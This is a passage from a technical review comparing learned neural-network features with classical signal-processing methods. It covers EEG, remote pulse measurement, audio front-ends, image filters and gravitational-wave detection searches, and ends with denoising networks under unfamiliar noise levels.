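The network's pooling probably explains this order. After each convolution, the network keeps only the largest of every three values. At 250 samples per second, one, two and three rounds of pooling cover 12, 36 and 108 milliseconds, or one cycle at about 83, 28 and 9 Hz. The largest value within a full cycle depends on the amplitude but hardly on the phase. An untrained network with the same pooling might therefore lose phase in the same order, and repeating the measurement on one would show how much of the order came from training.

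In the last layer, the inputs that most strongly activated the filters were no longer much closer to sine waves than to straight lines. Hartmann and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that these filters respond to more complex patterns, which FBCSP would not use.

### The pulse in a video of a face

Each heartbeat slightly changes how much light skin absorbs, so a camera can measure the pulse from a face. The heartbeat also moves the head a little. A network that estimates the pulse could use either effect. Zhan, Wang and de Haan (2020), in *Analysis of CNN-based remote-PPG to understand limitations and sensitivities*, designed experiments to find out which one such networks use.

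Blood absorbs green light more strongly than red, while head movement affects all colours alike. Zhan and colleagues trained a network with ten convolutional layers to estimate pulse from videos of people sitting still, then swapped colour channels in the test videos. When they swapped green and blue, the estimate was within 3 beats per minute of the reference in fewer than 40% of frames. Swapping red and blue reduced accuracy less. A network trained and tested on green alone also had a much smaller error than one trained and tested on red alone. They concluded that the network uses blood absorption.

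The shape of the face had little effect on accuracy. Rotating the test images by 90 or 180 degrees changed the error by less than 0.3 beats per minute, and a network trained on faces reduced to a single pixel did at least as well as the others. In the single-pixel network, the first-layer weights for red, green and blue lay along the direction $(0.46, -0.85, 0.25)$. Its components add up to −0.14, so a brightness change that is equal in all three channels has about a sixth of the effect of the same change in green alone.

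The network's use of colour resembles POS, a classical method that combines the colours so that equal changes in all of them cancel exactly. But the networks in the colour-swap tests were trained on labels produced by POS, which may have taught them to rely on colour. Repeating the swaps on a network trained on labels from an independent pulse sensor would remove that possibility.

An independent sensor brings its own difficulty, because the pulse reaches the finger and the face at different times. Zhan and colleagues delayed the labels by between 0 and 180 degrees of a pulse cycle, and the error was largest at 90 degrees. The network's input is the difference between two consecutive frames, so it can't shift its output in time. For a delay of $\varphi$, the label is

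$$\cos(\omega t - \varphi) = \cos\varphi\cos\omega t + \sin\varphi\sin\omega t,$$

and only the part proportional to $\cos\omega t$ is available from the current input. At 90 degrees, that part is zero. At 180 degrees the network learns the pulse upside down, which doesn't affect the estimated rate. In a second dataset, labels from a finger sensor gave the largest errors. Aligning them with the video reduced the error, and filtering out the higher harmonics reduced it further.

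The network also stopped behaving like POS when the brightness varied. Zhan and colleagues added an equal fluctuation to all three colours at 1.67 Hz, or 100 beats per minute, and the accuracy of the network trained on still faces fell almost to zero. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy videos raised accuracy to nearly 100%. POS needs no such examples because its formula removes these fluctuations.

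### Audio filters that stay near their starting values

Audio classifiers usually take a mel spectrogram as input. Tax and colleagues trained a network to imitate one, but several later systems replace it with filters that train together with the classifier. SincNet, which Ravanelli and Bengio introduced in 2018, uses filters of the form

$$g[n] = 2f_2\,\mathrm{sinc}(2\pi f_2 n) - 2f_1\,\mathrm{sinc}(2\pi f_1 n), \qquad \mathrm{sinc}(x) = \frac{\sin x}{x}.$$

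Each filter passes frequencies between $f_1$ and $f_2$, and training adjusts only those two numbers.

*LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) uses Gabor filters, which are complex sinusoids that fade in and out along a Gaussian curve. The system learns the centre frequency and bandwidth of each filter. It squares the magnitude of each filter's output, smooths it over time and compresses it with per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), which divides the energy in each band by a running average of its recent values, adds an offset and raises the result to a power. It also learns the smoothing and compression parameters.

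SincNet and LEAF constrain their filters to be band-pass, so finding band-pass filters after training shows nothing about learning. Zeghidour and colleagues also started from the same Gabor filters as LEAF but let training change all 401 samples of each filter freely. They found that the filters became spiky and irregular, and judged this approach prone to overfitting.

LEAF averaged 76.9% accuracy over eight tasks, from birdsong detection to language identification, compared with 73.9% for a standard mel front-end. Most of the gain came from replacing logarithmic compression with PCEN. Mel filters with PCEN reached 76.4%, while LEAF's filters with logarithmic compression reached 74.6%. The trained filters stayed close to their mel-scale initialization, which Zeghidour and colleagues took as a sign that the mel scale is a strong starting point.

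Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) tested that interpretation in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn* by initializing LEAF's filters in four ways. Two followed the mel and Bark scales, which are based on human hearing, one spaced the filters evenly, and one placed them at random. The tasks were detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 bird species.

To measure movement, they treated each filter's frequency response as a probability distribution and computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between its starting and final forms. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Shifting a Gaussian response by one standard deviation gives a distance of 0.40.

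| Starting filters | Distance moved, speech | F1 score, speech | Distance moved, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 71.5% |

The evenly spaced filters moved only about a sixth of a standard deviation and scored highest, although they should have moved towards the mel scale if it were the best arrangement for speech. The filters in earlier work therefore stayed near the mel scale at least partly because they started there. The three regular arrangements scored nearly the same, which suggests that the filters' exact positions matter little, perhaps because the classifier adjusts to whatever filters it receives. The random filters did worse on speech and training did not fix them, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to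 the optimisation. Their plain mel spectrogram, with no learned filters, also separated speech from noise better than any version of LEAF by one measure, the area under the detection curve (0.881 against at most 0.858).

How far the filters move also depends on the training objective. Yadav and Zeghidour (2022), in *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, trained LEAF and SincNet on a large collection of sounds, once with labels and once without, by learning to recognise whether two short clips came from the same recording. With labels, the filters stayed close to their initial arrangement, and mel initialisation gave slightly better results than random initialisation. LEAF's filters moved much further when trained without labels, even with mel initialisation.

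Yadav and Zeghidour then froze the networks trained without labels and fitted a linear classifier for spoken commands on top. Random starts did better here than mel starts, but most of the differences are too small to trust. LEAF was 75.0% accurate from a mel start and 76.1% and 75.8% from two kinds of random start, with standard deviations of up to 3.3 points over three runs. When they fixed the PCEN settings, the gap widened to 5 to 6 points and LEAF's accuracy fell to between 57% and 64%, close to the mel baseline's 61.2%. Learned compression again contributed far more than learned filter positions.

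The randomly initialized filters ended up almost evenly spaced in frequency. Frequencies drawn uniformly at random are close to evenly spaced once sorted, so some of this pattern was there before training.

### Filters that change with the input

LEAF's filters stop changing once training ends. In *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025) tested Ada-FE, a front-end whose filters also change during use. A fixed layer of Gabor filters feeds a second layer whose bandwidths change every 11 milliseconds. A small network and a hand-written rule determine each bandwidth from the signal in the previous frame. Quiet sounds get narrow filters with high gain and loud sounds get broad ones with low gain, as in the inner ear.

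With the same classifier after each front-end, Ada-FE outperformed LEAF on all eight datasets. The lead was large for environmental sounds (64.8% against 51.2%) and small for spoken commands (90.8% against 89.9%). Zhang and colleagues also switched off the adaptation, which leaves a front-end with no learned parts. On the six datasets where they report this, LEAF beat the fixed version by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while Ada-FE beat it by 3.5 to 15. The adaptation seems to matter more than learning a better fixed set of filters. But the comparison has no mel baseline, and Ada-FE and LEAF pass different features to the classifier, so the gap between them does not come from adaptation alone.

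Training could replace the hand-written rule for adjusting the filters. A version in which the small network alone set the bandwidths did as well or better on most datasets. But removing the fixed Gabor layer in front of the filters lowered accuracy on every dataset where Zhang and colleagues tried it.

### Eight image filters

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network for image recognition in which each spatial filter processes a single channel and a separate step mixes the channels. All its spatial processing therefore happens in 7 × 7 filters, which are easy to inspect. Babaiee and colleagues grouped millions of such filters from trained networks and found that eight shapes could replace them all.

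*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) compares the eight learned filters with scale-space theory. This classical theory starts from requirements that any early stage of vision should meet, and concludes that such a stage should blur the image with Gaussian filters and take differences of the result. One learned filter resembles a small blur, six resemble differences between neighbouring pixels of a slightly blurred image, and one resembles a sharpening filter. The best-fitting blur is very slight, giving a weight along each axis of 0.71 to the central pixel, 0.13 to each neighbour and 0.01 to the next pixel on each side.

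They then replaced every spatial filter in a trained ConvNeXt with the closest of the eight ideal shapes, scaled and shifted to fit, and changed nothing else. Accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, fell from 82.8% to 65.7%. The ideal filters preserve much of the computation, but the 17-point loss suggests that the learned filters are not nearly identical to them. Some of the loss must come from using only eight shapes for 6,624 filters.

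When Lindeberg and colleagues froze the ideal filters and trained the rest of the network for 300 epochs, accuracy rose to 82.5%. Freezing the eight learned shapes instead gave 82.7%. Ideal filters are therefore sufficient for the task, though about a quarter of a point less accurate than the learned shapes.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about learning. The choice of shape for each position came from a fully trained ConvNeXt, and the other weights started from a pretrained one, so information from learned filters had already shaped the network. Retraining also lets the other weights compensate for an unsuitable filter. The published comparison does not include a run with eight arbitrary shapes frozen under the same conditions, which would show whether the scale-space shapes have a particular advantage.

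### Other causes of a resemblance

Some classical-looking filters are almost unavoidable in a convolutional network. Nearly every filter passes some frequencies more strongly than others, and even the simple weights $(1, 0, -1)$ form a band-pass filter. Their magnitude response is $2|\sin\omega|$, which is zero for a constant signal and for the fastest possible oscillation, and largest halfway between. Finding band-pass filters in a trained convolutional network is therefore little evidence that training produced them, unless an untrained network lacks them.

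Fully connected layers remove this cause, because they don't slide a filter along the input, but they can still learn classical features from random weights. Verma (2023), in *Neural Architectures Learning Fourier Transforms, Signal Processing and Much More*, trained such a network to estimate pitch from 640-sample snippets of sound. Some of its 2,048 first-layer units learned sinusoids that faded at both ends, like the windowed sinusoids of a spectrogram. Units in the second layer added up the responses at a pitch and its multiples, as a classical comb filter does.

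Verma plots nine hand-picked weight patterns, which don't show how common the sinusoids are. Another plot sorts all 2,048 units by peak frequency. Random weights sorted this way would also produce a rising curve, but it would be close to a straight line. In the network trained for pitch estimation, the units instead bunched at low frequencies, and in a network trained to classify sounds they were distributed differently.

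The data may explain the sinusoids in the weights. If snippets start at random moments, the correlation between two samples depends only on the time between them, and the strongest patterns in such data are approximately sinusoids. The sinusoids would then be evidence about the recordings as much as about the network. Lukoianov and colleagues similarly traced locality in image networks to the statistics of the images.

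A network can learn a feature that a classical method uses without learning the same algorithm. Suppose one rhythm has amplitude 1 throughout a one-second trial, and another has amplitude 2 for a quarter of a second and is silent otherwise. Both have a mean power of 0.5, so a detector based on mean power, like FBCSP, gives them the same score, while one based on the largest value scores the second twice as high. Raising the amplitude increases the output of both detectors, so the perturbation test that Schirrmeister and colleagues used cannot distinguish them. Their deep network uses max pooling, and its errors differed significantly from those of the shallow network in seven entries of the confusion matrix, which hints that the two networks compute different things.

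Separating these explanations takes several controls. Measurements on an untrained network, as in the EEG study, show what the architecture contributes. Training from several starting points, as Anderson and colleagues did, exposes features that come from initialisation. Training an architecture without the suspected bias tests whether the feature depends on that bias, and labels from an independent instrument prevent a classical method from influencing the network through its training targets. To test whether the network uses the same algorithm as the classical method, one can construct inputs on which the candidate algorithms give different results, such as the two rhythms above, or substitute the classical operation into the trained network without retraining. Of the studies here, only Lindeberg and colleagues' made that substitution, and it had the largest loss of accuracy.

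## Gravitational-wave searches on recorded detector noise

Gravitational-wave astronomers have compared learned and classical searches on the same recordings for years. Their main classical method searches the data with a bank of templates. In 2017, a network by Gabbard and colleagues nearly equalled this method, but only in simulated Gaussian noise.

The signals come from two black holes or neutron stars that spiral together and merge. The wave's frequency and strength rise as they approach each other, at a speed that depends mainly on a combination of the two masses called the chirp mass:

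$$\mathcal M = \left(\frac{m_1^3\, m_2^3}{m_1+m_2}\right)^{1/5}.$$

Long gravitational-wave signals have been much harder for networks to detect than short ones. To a first approximation, the signal from two merging black holes of 25 solar masses each lasts 1.3 seconds above 20 Hz, while the signal from two merging neutron stars of 1.4 solar masses each lasts about 160 seconds.

### How real noise departs from the model

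The matched filter is optimal for one known signal in stationary Gaussian noise with a known spectrum. Nagarajan and Messenger (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem*, describe four ways a real search departs from these conditions. The signal's parameters are unknown, the noise changes over time, the search has only an estimate of the noise spectrum, and the detectors produce glitches, which are short non-Gaussian disturbances.

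Searches first whiten the data by dividing its Fourier transform by the square root of the noise power at each frequency, so that the noise is equally strong at all frequencies. They must estimate the noise power from the recording itself, and they then treat the estimate as exact. If the noise power rises by 21% after the estimate, the whitened noise is 10% larger than estimated, and a threshold at an SNR of 8 is only 7.3 standard deviations out. For one template with unknown phase, Gaussian noise exceeds an SNR of $t$ with probability $e^{-t^2/2}$, so this rise makes false alarms about 260 times as frequent.

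Nagarajan and Messenger counted 16,531 glitches at LIGO's Hanford detector and 28,739 at its Livingston detector in 30 days of data, or about one every 2.6 minutes and one every 1.5 minutes. A loud glitch can correlate strongly with some template even though it looks nothing like a merger.

*Deep learning search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (Mobilia, Dal Canton and Guidi, 2026) describes the usual defence against glitches, a consistency test. The search splits the template into frequency bands that should each supply an equal share of the SNR, then adds up the squared departures from those shares to get a statistic called $\chi^2$. With 16 bands and an SNR of 10, each band should supply 0.625. A real signal that fits the template gives a $\chi^2$ of about 30. A glitch whose SNR comes entirely from one band gives 1,500, so the search ranks it lower. However, the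 test also lowers the ranking of real signals that the template bank represents badly.

No formula describes every kind of glitch, so nobody can derive the optimal detector for recorded data. A network trained on real noise could in principle do better than matched filtering.

### False alarm rate and sensitive distance

A search gives each candidate a score. The false alarm rate at a given threshold is the number of noise events that score above it, divided by the duration of the data searched. In the fourth observing run of LIGO and its partner observatories, the threshold for public alerts was about one false alarm a month. That is more than 10,000 times lower than the lowest false alarm rate in Gabbard and colleagues' comparison.

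Measuring such low rates requires a lot of data without signals. Astronomers produce it with time slides, which shift one detector's recording relative to the other's by more than the 10 milliseconds a gravitational wave can take to travel between the two sites. No real wave can then appear in both recordings at matching times, so every coincidence is a false alarm. Repeating this with many shifts turns a few months of recordings into years of background data.

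To measure sensitivity, researchers add simulated signals to real noise and count how many the search finds at a fixed false alarm rate. If the signals are spread evenly through a volume $V_{\max}$, the sensitive volume and the sensitive distance are

$$V = V_{\max}\,\frac{N_{\text{found}}}{N_{\text{added}}}, \qquad D = \left(\frac{3V}{4\pi}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Because volume grows as the cube of distance, a search with 70% of another's sensitive distance covers only 34% of its volume.

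### The 2022 mock data challenge

In *MLGWSC-1*, Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues (2022) tested different searches on the same data. They prepared four datasets, each with a month of noise for the two LIGO detectors. The first had Gaussian noise with a known spectrum and signals lasting about a second. The second used spectra measured from real data and signals of up to about 20 seconds. In the third, the spectrum varied between segments and the black holes' spins could point in any direction, which makes the waveforms more complicated. The fourth had the same kinds of signals as the third, in noise recorded in 2019. Each group submitted one program, and the organisers generated the final datasets only after the submission deadline.

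Two of the six entries were established searches. PyCBC is a matched-filter program that several groups have used for gravitational-wave catalogues, and cWB looks for excess power that appears in both detectors. The table gives the sensitive distance at one false alarm a month, in megaparsecs (1 Mpc is about 3.26 million light-years).

| Entry | Method | Simulated noise, dataset 1 | Simulated noise, dataset 3 | Recorded noise, dataset 4 |
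|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | Matched filtering | 2,492 | 1,577 | 1,544 |
| cWB | Excess power | not run | 1,252 | 1,229 |
| TPI FSU Jena | Convolutional network | 2,363 | 1,488 | 0 |
| Virgo-AUTh | Residual network of 54 layers | 2,116 | 1,241 | 1,092 |
| CNN-Coinc | Convolutional network applied to each detector | 1,002 | 402 | 0 |
| MFCNN | Network with templates in its first layer | 779 | 356 | 650 |

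The best network reached about 95% of PyCBC's distance in simulated noise, but only about 70% in recorded noise, where a different network was best. The Jena network, the best in simulated noise, found nothing in recorded noise at this false alarm rate, even though its developers had also trained it on recorded noise. At 100 false alarms a month it reached 258 Mpc, compared with 1,609 Mpc for the Virgo-AUTh network. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the Virgo-AUTh network, a deeper residual network, can represent glitches better, but they did not test this.

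The MFCNN entry used 25 randomly drawn waveforms as the weights of its first layer. Such a layer can in principle compute a template bank exactly, but Gabbard and colleagues needed 8,056 templates to cover a similar range of masses. MFCNN was far less sensitive than the best networks without templates, although it was the second-best network in recorded noise. It also differed from the other entries in its later layers, training and scoring rule, so its result does not show whether the templates helped.

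Scores at one false alarm a month are also fragile, because the background is only a month long. The one or two loudest noise events set the threshold, so a single glitch can remove many detections.

The networks were much faster. Virgo-AUTh analysed a month of data in about 1.5 hours on one GPU, while PyCBC needed the equivalent of about 45 hours on 16 processor cores. However, Schäfer and colleagues estimate that the masses in the challenge account for only about 1% of the templates in a full search, so the networks were faster on the part of the search that needs the least computation.

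### Why a narrower search can look better

The Virgo-AUTh team developed its network into a search called AresGW, which later overtook PyCBC on the fourth dataset. In Nagarajan and Messenger's comparison, AresGW has a sensitive distance of 1,574 Mpc at one false alarm a month, compared with 1,539 Mpc for PyCBC. But AresGW found 2,893 of the added signals, compared with 3,857 for PyCBC.

The way the challenge computed distance partly explains this. The organisers placed light binaries closer to Earth so that enough of them would be detectable, then corrected for this by giving each detection a weight proportional to $\mathcal M^{5/2}$. One detected pair of 50-solar-mass black holes counts as much as 136 detected pairs of 7 solar masses. A search that misses light binaries therefore loses little distance.

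Missing light binaries can help a search find heavy ones. AresGW analyses one second of data at a time, too little to contain most of a light binary's signal. Nagarajan and Messenger argue that such a network in effect searches a narrower range of masses, so there are fewer signals that noise could resemble. In Gaussian noise, a search with a tenth as many independent templates could lower its threshold from an SNR of 8 to 7.7 at the same false alarm rate. It would then detect heavy binaries 4% farther away, in a volume 12% larger. PyCBC could gain in the same way by not searching for light binaries.

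Counting detections avoids the weighting, but the count still depends on which masses the experimenter chose to simulate. Nagarajan and Messenger therefore also compare detections at each chirp mass.

### Sage and its eleven biases

Nagarajan and Messenger list 11 sources of bias that make a network learn some signals better than others or make its results look better than they are. Seven come from the training data. A window may be too short to hold a long signal, or a mass distribution may produce few long signals. When they drew both masses uniformly between 7 and 50 solar masses, only 4.6% of signals lasted more than four seconds and 0.22% more than eight. Other training-data problems include signals too weak to tell from noise and too little variety in the noise.

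Two biases come from the network. Long signals are harder to learn because the network must connect distant parts of its input, and networks tend to learn slowly varying features before rapidly varying ones. The other two come from the experimenter, who may use a misleading score or let information from the test data into training.

Their search, Sage, is designed to reduce all of these at once. It takes in 12 seconds of data from each detector, or 24,576 samples. The chirp formula gives the highest frequency that any signal in the chosen mass range can have at each moment before the merger. Sage uses this to keep 2,048 samples per second around the merger and as few as 128 per second early in the window. Sage applies filters of five different lengths in parallel, and a residual network with attention layers combines the results from the detectors. It outputs a detection score and also estimates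 the chirp mass and merger time, which Nagarajan and Messenger included to help it learn what signals look like.

Sage also simplifies classical whitening by using one fixed spectrum per detector instead of estimating a new one for each stretch of data, and no noticeable loss was observed. The network was trained on 80 million examples, with new signals generated throughout training and noise drawn from about 160 days of recordings. For 40% of the noise examples, the spectrum was replaced with one measured at another time.

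| Search | Sensitive distance (Mpc), one false alarm a month | Signals found, one false alarm a month | Signals found, ten false alarms a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | 1,539 | 3,857 | 4,364 |
| AresGW | 1,574 | 2,893 | 3,878 |
| Sage, with noise spectra from the test month | 1,638 | 4,290 | 4,760 |
| Sage, with noise spectra from the training data only | 1,553 | 3,306 | 4,731 |

In the headline result, Sage found 11.2% more signals than PyCBC at one false alarm a month. Both searches found 3,344 of the signals, Sage alone found another 946, and PyCBC alone found another 513. But in this run the altered training noise used spectra measured from the test month, which would not be available in advance to a live search. With spectra from the training period only, Sage found 14% fewer signals than PyCBC at one false alarm a month, but 8% more at ten. Nagarajan and Messenger also chose the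 final weights from five candidates by counting detections on the test data, which favours Sage.

The comparison also favours Sage because its best run was trained on the same mass distribution used in the test, whereas PyCBC was not tuned to that distribution. Nagarajan and Messenger expect that tuning would help PyCBC find more heavy binaries, but they leave this for later work.

Other runs show that much of the difficulty lies in recorded noise. When Sage was trained with more long signals and tested in simulated Gaussian noise, it found almost the same number of signals as PyCBC at every chirp mass. With the same mass distribution in recorded noise, it found only 2,316 signals at one false alarm a month. Starting training with the test distribution and gradually changing to the one with more long signals raised this to 3,341.

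Nagarajan and Messenger then removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time. Training on a fixed set of a million signals and 21 days of noise greatly reduced detections, even after they retuned the settings. Replacing Sage's network with a standard ResNet-50 also greatly reduced detections, and a ResNet-152, which has slightly more weights than Sage, did even worse. Removing the estimates of chirp mass and merger time from the ResNet-50 version reduced detections further.

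They attribute ResNet-152's result purely to the network's lack of suitable inductive biases. The experiment doesn't fully support this claim, because all the networks trained for the same number of steps and a large general-purpose network may need more. None of their ablations removed the variable sampling rate, so its contribution is unknown.

### A transformer that handles the detectors separately

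AresGW and Sage read both detectors' data together, which lets them check whether a signal looks consistent at the two sites. But the network has to run again for every time slide, because each slide creates new pairs of recordings. CASTOR, the search presented in *A Fast and Scalable Transformer Pipeline for Binary Black Hole Detection* (Chatterjee, Petulante and colleagues, 2026), avoids these repeated runs.

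CASTOR applies the same small transformer, a network built from attention layers, to one second of whitened data from each detector. It has 2.9 million weights and gives each detector $d$ a score $s_d$, which is the logarithm of the estimated odds that a signal is present. A fixed formula combines the two scores:

$$\ln\left(e^{s_H} + e^{s_L} + e^{s_H+s_L}\right).$$

The combined score is 10.0 when both sites score 5, but also when a glitch scores 10 at one site and −5 at the other. CASTOR therefore adds a bonus of up to 4 when the network places the merger at nearly the same time in both recordings. Each time slide only requires repeating this arithmetic on stored scores. Ten slides of 95 days of data gave about 2.6 years of background, and the whole analysis took around five hours on one GPU.

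On the challenge's recorded noise, CASTOR reached 1,350 Mpc at one false alarm a month, less than Sage, AresGW or PyCBC. The gap is consistent with Chatterjee and colleagues' point that a network has more information when it processes both detectors' data together. But Sage also has a much longer window and a different training set, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from processing the detectors separately.

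CASTOR was also tested on 31 known mergers in data from November 2019 to March 2020. It found 14 of them at a false-alarm rate of one per month or lower. It found 11 of the 14 mergers for which the best estimates of both masses lay between 10 and 50 solar masses, the main training range, and three of the other 17.

A second transformer did much worse, reaching only 904 Mpc on the recorded noise. It was adapted from OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper and had about 39 million weights. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the gap partly to its input, a spectrogram rescaled separately for each stretch of data, which removes information about absolute signal strength. Anders and colleagues' rescaling of radio recordings also removes this information.

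### Aframe in live operation

Aframe has been used on live data more than any other learned search. Its input is a 1.5-second window of data from the two LIGO detectors, one channel per detector, whitened using a noise spectrum estimated from the preceding 64 seconds. The network is a ResNet-34, a standard residual network for images, changed to use one-dimensional convolutions. Aframe slides the window along the data, computes a single score at each position, and groups nearby high scores into candidate events.

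Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity*, describe how they train a network to reject glitches. They use recorded noise, choosing times independently for the two detectors so that no real signal appears in both. The signal examples contain simulated mergers, but so do some of the noise examples, either in only one detector or with the two detectors' signals swapped. The network must label these as noise, so it learns to require a consistent signal at both sites.

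The Aframe network ran during the second half of the fourth observing run and detected 23 black-hole mergers as the data arrived. Template-based searches also found all 23, so the detections show that the network works on new data, but not that it finds mergers the classical searches miss.

Aframe is about as sensitive as template searches above about 25 solar masses but loses sensitivity below that mass, because lighter binaries have longer signals that do not fit in its 1.5-second window. Lengthening the window alone did not solve the problem. The signal from two neutron stars stays in the detectors' frequency band for minutes, so at a few thousand samples per second it is spread thinly across hundreds of thousands of samples.

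### Shortening neutron-star signals before the network

Gupta and colleagues instead transformed the data so that a long signal becomes short. To leading order, the phase of a merger signal at frequency $f$ depends only on the chirp mass:

$$\Psi(f) = \frac{3}{128}\left(\frac{c^3}{\pi f\, G\mathcal M}\right)^{5/3},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ the speed of light. Different frequencies arrive at different times because of this phase. Subtracting it lines them all up at the merger, a step known as heterodyning or demodulation. For whitened data $\tilde d_w(f)$ and a reference phase $\Psi_{\text{ref}}$, the result is

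$$d^{H}(t) = 2\int_0^\infty \tilde d_w(f)\, e^{-i\Psi_{\text{ref}}(f)}\, e^{2\pi i f t}\, df.$$

If a signal had 100 frequency components of size 1, they would add up to 100 when in phase but typically to only about 10 when their phases were scattered. Gaussian noise already has random phases, so the transformation leaves its statistics unchanged. The formula is nearly a matched filter, but it uses only the phase of the expected waveform, not its amplitude, so it weights all frequencies equally.

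The chirp mass is unknown, so the search tries many values:

1. It whitens eight seconds of data from each detector.
2. It demodulates the data against 100 reference phases, for chirp masses between 1 and 2.5 solar masses. With two detectors, this gives 200 channels.
3. It smooths each channel with a moving average and combines the two detectors' channels for each reference phase as the square root of the sum of their squares.
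4. It ranks the reference phases by the highest peak in the combined channel and keeps the best ten.
5. It passes 1.5 seconds of the corresponding 20 channels to the same ResNet-34, changed only to accept 20 input channels instead of two.

A merger produces a high peak in both detectors for reference phases with chirp masses close to its own. The 100 reference phases therefore act as a sparse template bank, and the network makes the final decision.

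Gupta and colleagues trained Aframe on data from November 2019 to January 2020 and tested it on data from May and June 2019, with ten years of background from time slides. Its sensitive volume was comparable to that of three matched-filter searches. It was larger than all three for pairs of 1.8 or 2.0 solar masses, but slightly smaller for pairs of 1.4 solar masses at rates below one false alarm a year.

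They partly attribute the shortfall to the eight-second window. By the leading-order formula, two neutron stars of 1.4 solar masses each have already reached about 61 Hz eight seconds before they merge, so the search discards their signal below that frequency. Two stars of 2.0 solar masses each have reached only about 49 Hz by then, so more of their signal falls inside the window.

Another test used 1,790 simulated neutron-star signals that the observatories had prepared to check their alert system. Each signal had an SNR above 8 across the two detectors, and the simulated stars had masses between 1 and 2.05 solar masses.

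| Search | Found at one false alarm a month | Found at one false alarm a year | Found at one a month, both masses above 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aframe | 671 | 572 | 34 |
| MBTA | 648 | 619 | 19 |
| GstLAL | 528 | 497 | 15 |
| SPIIR | 462 | 414 | 13 |
| PyCBC | 286 | 187 | 6 |

The other four searches use matched filtering. Aframe found the most signals at one false alarm a month, but MBTA found more at one a year. Aframe lost 15% of its detections at the stricter rate and MBTA only about 4%, so the loudest noise events still limit Aframe more than MBTA.

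Nagarajan and Messenger's warning about narrow searches also applies here, because this version of Aframe looks only for neutron-star pairs, while the matched-filter searches cover a wider range of masses. Gupta and colleagues doubled this version's false alarm rates to account for running it alongside the black-hole version. However, the matched-filter searches also look for pairs of one neutron star and one black hole, which neither version of Aframe targets.

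Aframe needs only one GPU to run live, while a template search needs up to 1,000 processor cores. Aframe registers a candidate about 4.7 seconds after the data arrive, compared with about 10 seconds for the matched-filter searches. Training took 96 hours on one GPU.

### Reading the output of a template bank

Mobilia and colleagues rely more on matched filtering and use a residual network to interpret its output. They built a bank of 5,448 templates that vary only in chirp mass, whereas a full search uses hundreds of thousands or millions. For each template, they computed the SNR over time and cut out four seconds around the merger. They stacked these curves into an image, where a real signal leaves a characteristic pattern because templates with too high or too low a chirp mass respond at slightly different times. The network classifies each image as signal or noise, and the search omits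 the $\chi^2$ test.

Mobilia and colleagues compared the network with a standard matched-filter search in simulated noise. The network did as well or better when the data contained artificial glitches, or when the signals had features missing from the templates, such as elongated orbits. In pure Gaussian noise, it missed some ordinary black-hole and neutron-star mergers. This is unsurprising because matched filtering is close to optimal in Gaussian noise, and they had shrunk each map from about 45 million values to 131,072 pixels to save memory. They say the method still needs to be tested on real detector data.

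### How much the classical step contributes

The best evidence in this field for adding a classical step to a network comes from heterodyning. A network that had been weak on long signals became competitive with template searches in recorded noise, at false alarm rates that matter to astronomers. However, the evidence is for the whole system, so it is harder to tell how much each part contributed.

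Gupta and colleagues tried other inputs. In one version, a network read the last four seconds as a time series while a second network read the preceding 16 seconds as a spectrogram, and the earlier data added nothing. An eight-second spectrogram did worse than four seconds of ordinary whitened data. Heterodyning gave the best results, but that version used eight seconds of data and selected the ten most promising channels. They did not run the same network on eight seconds of whitened data without heterodyning, which would separate the effect of the transformation from that of the longer window. They also did not report a search that ranks candidates by the height of the demodulated peak alone, which would show how much the network adds.

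Besides classical preprocessing, changing a network's architecture can help it detect long signals. Joshi and Prix made a network sensitive to ten-day signals from one known direction by widening its first filters. Sage shortens its input by lowering the sampling rate early in the signal, but a plain ResNet-50 did much worse than Sage's network on this input. A plain ResNet-34 was enough for Aframe after heterodyning. The difference may be because lowering the sampling rate reduces the number of samples but leaves the signal spread over many seconds, whereas heterodyning gathers it into a short peak. Sage searched for black holes and the heterodyned Aframe for neutron stars, so testing this explanation would require trying both kinds of input on the same signals.

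## Performance when the data differ from the training data

A classical method is a formula with parameters that an engineer can change, such as the noise variance. For a signal of independent samples with variance 1, in white noise of variance 1, the Wiener filter multiplies each noisy sample by 0.5 and has a mean squared error of 0.5. If the noise variance rises to 9, the formula gives a multiplier of 0.1 and an error of 0.9. A filter left at 0.5 has an error of 2.5, which is worse than the error of 1 from always guessing zero.

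A network trained only at the first noise level could match the Wiener filter perfectly at that level by storing just the number 0.5. Its score would not show whether it had learned the method or one instance of it. Testing the network under a distribution shift, where the data differ from the training data, can show this.

Networks fail on data that differ from their training data for at least three reasons. The architecture may lack an invariance that the problem has. The network may have learned assumptions about the signal that are specific to its training examples. Or the measurements may determine the answer so weakly that every method is unreliable. Engineered methods can fail for all three reasons too, but their failures are usually easier to repair.

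### Unfamiliar noise levels

In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of convolutional network to remove Gaussian noise from photographs without giving them the noise level. All four worked well within the range of noise levels they had trained on and much worse outside it. For example, a network trained on noise with standard deviations up to 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, performed poorly at 90.

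To find the cause, Mohan and colleagues split the network's output into two parts. For a given input $y$, each ReLU unit is either on or off, so the whole network reduces to a matrix and a constant:

$$f(y) = A_y\, y + b_y.$$

The vector $b_y$ is the combined effect of the constants that the layers add. It was small inside the training range and grew sharply beyond it. As it grew, the network removed much less noise than was present.

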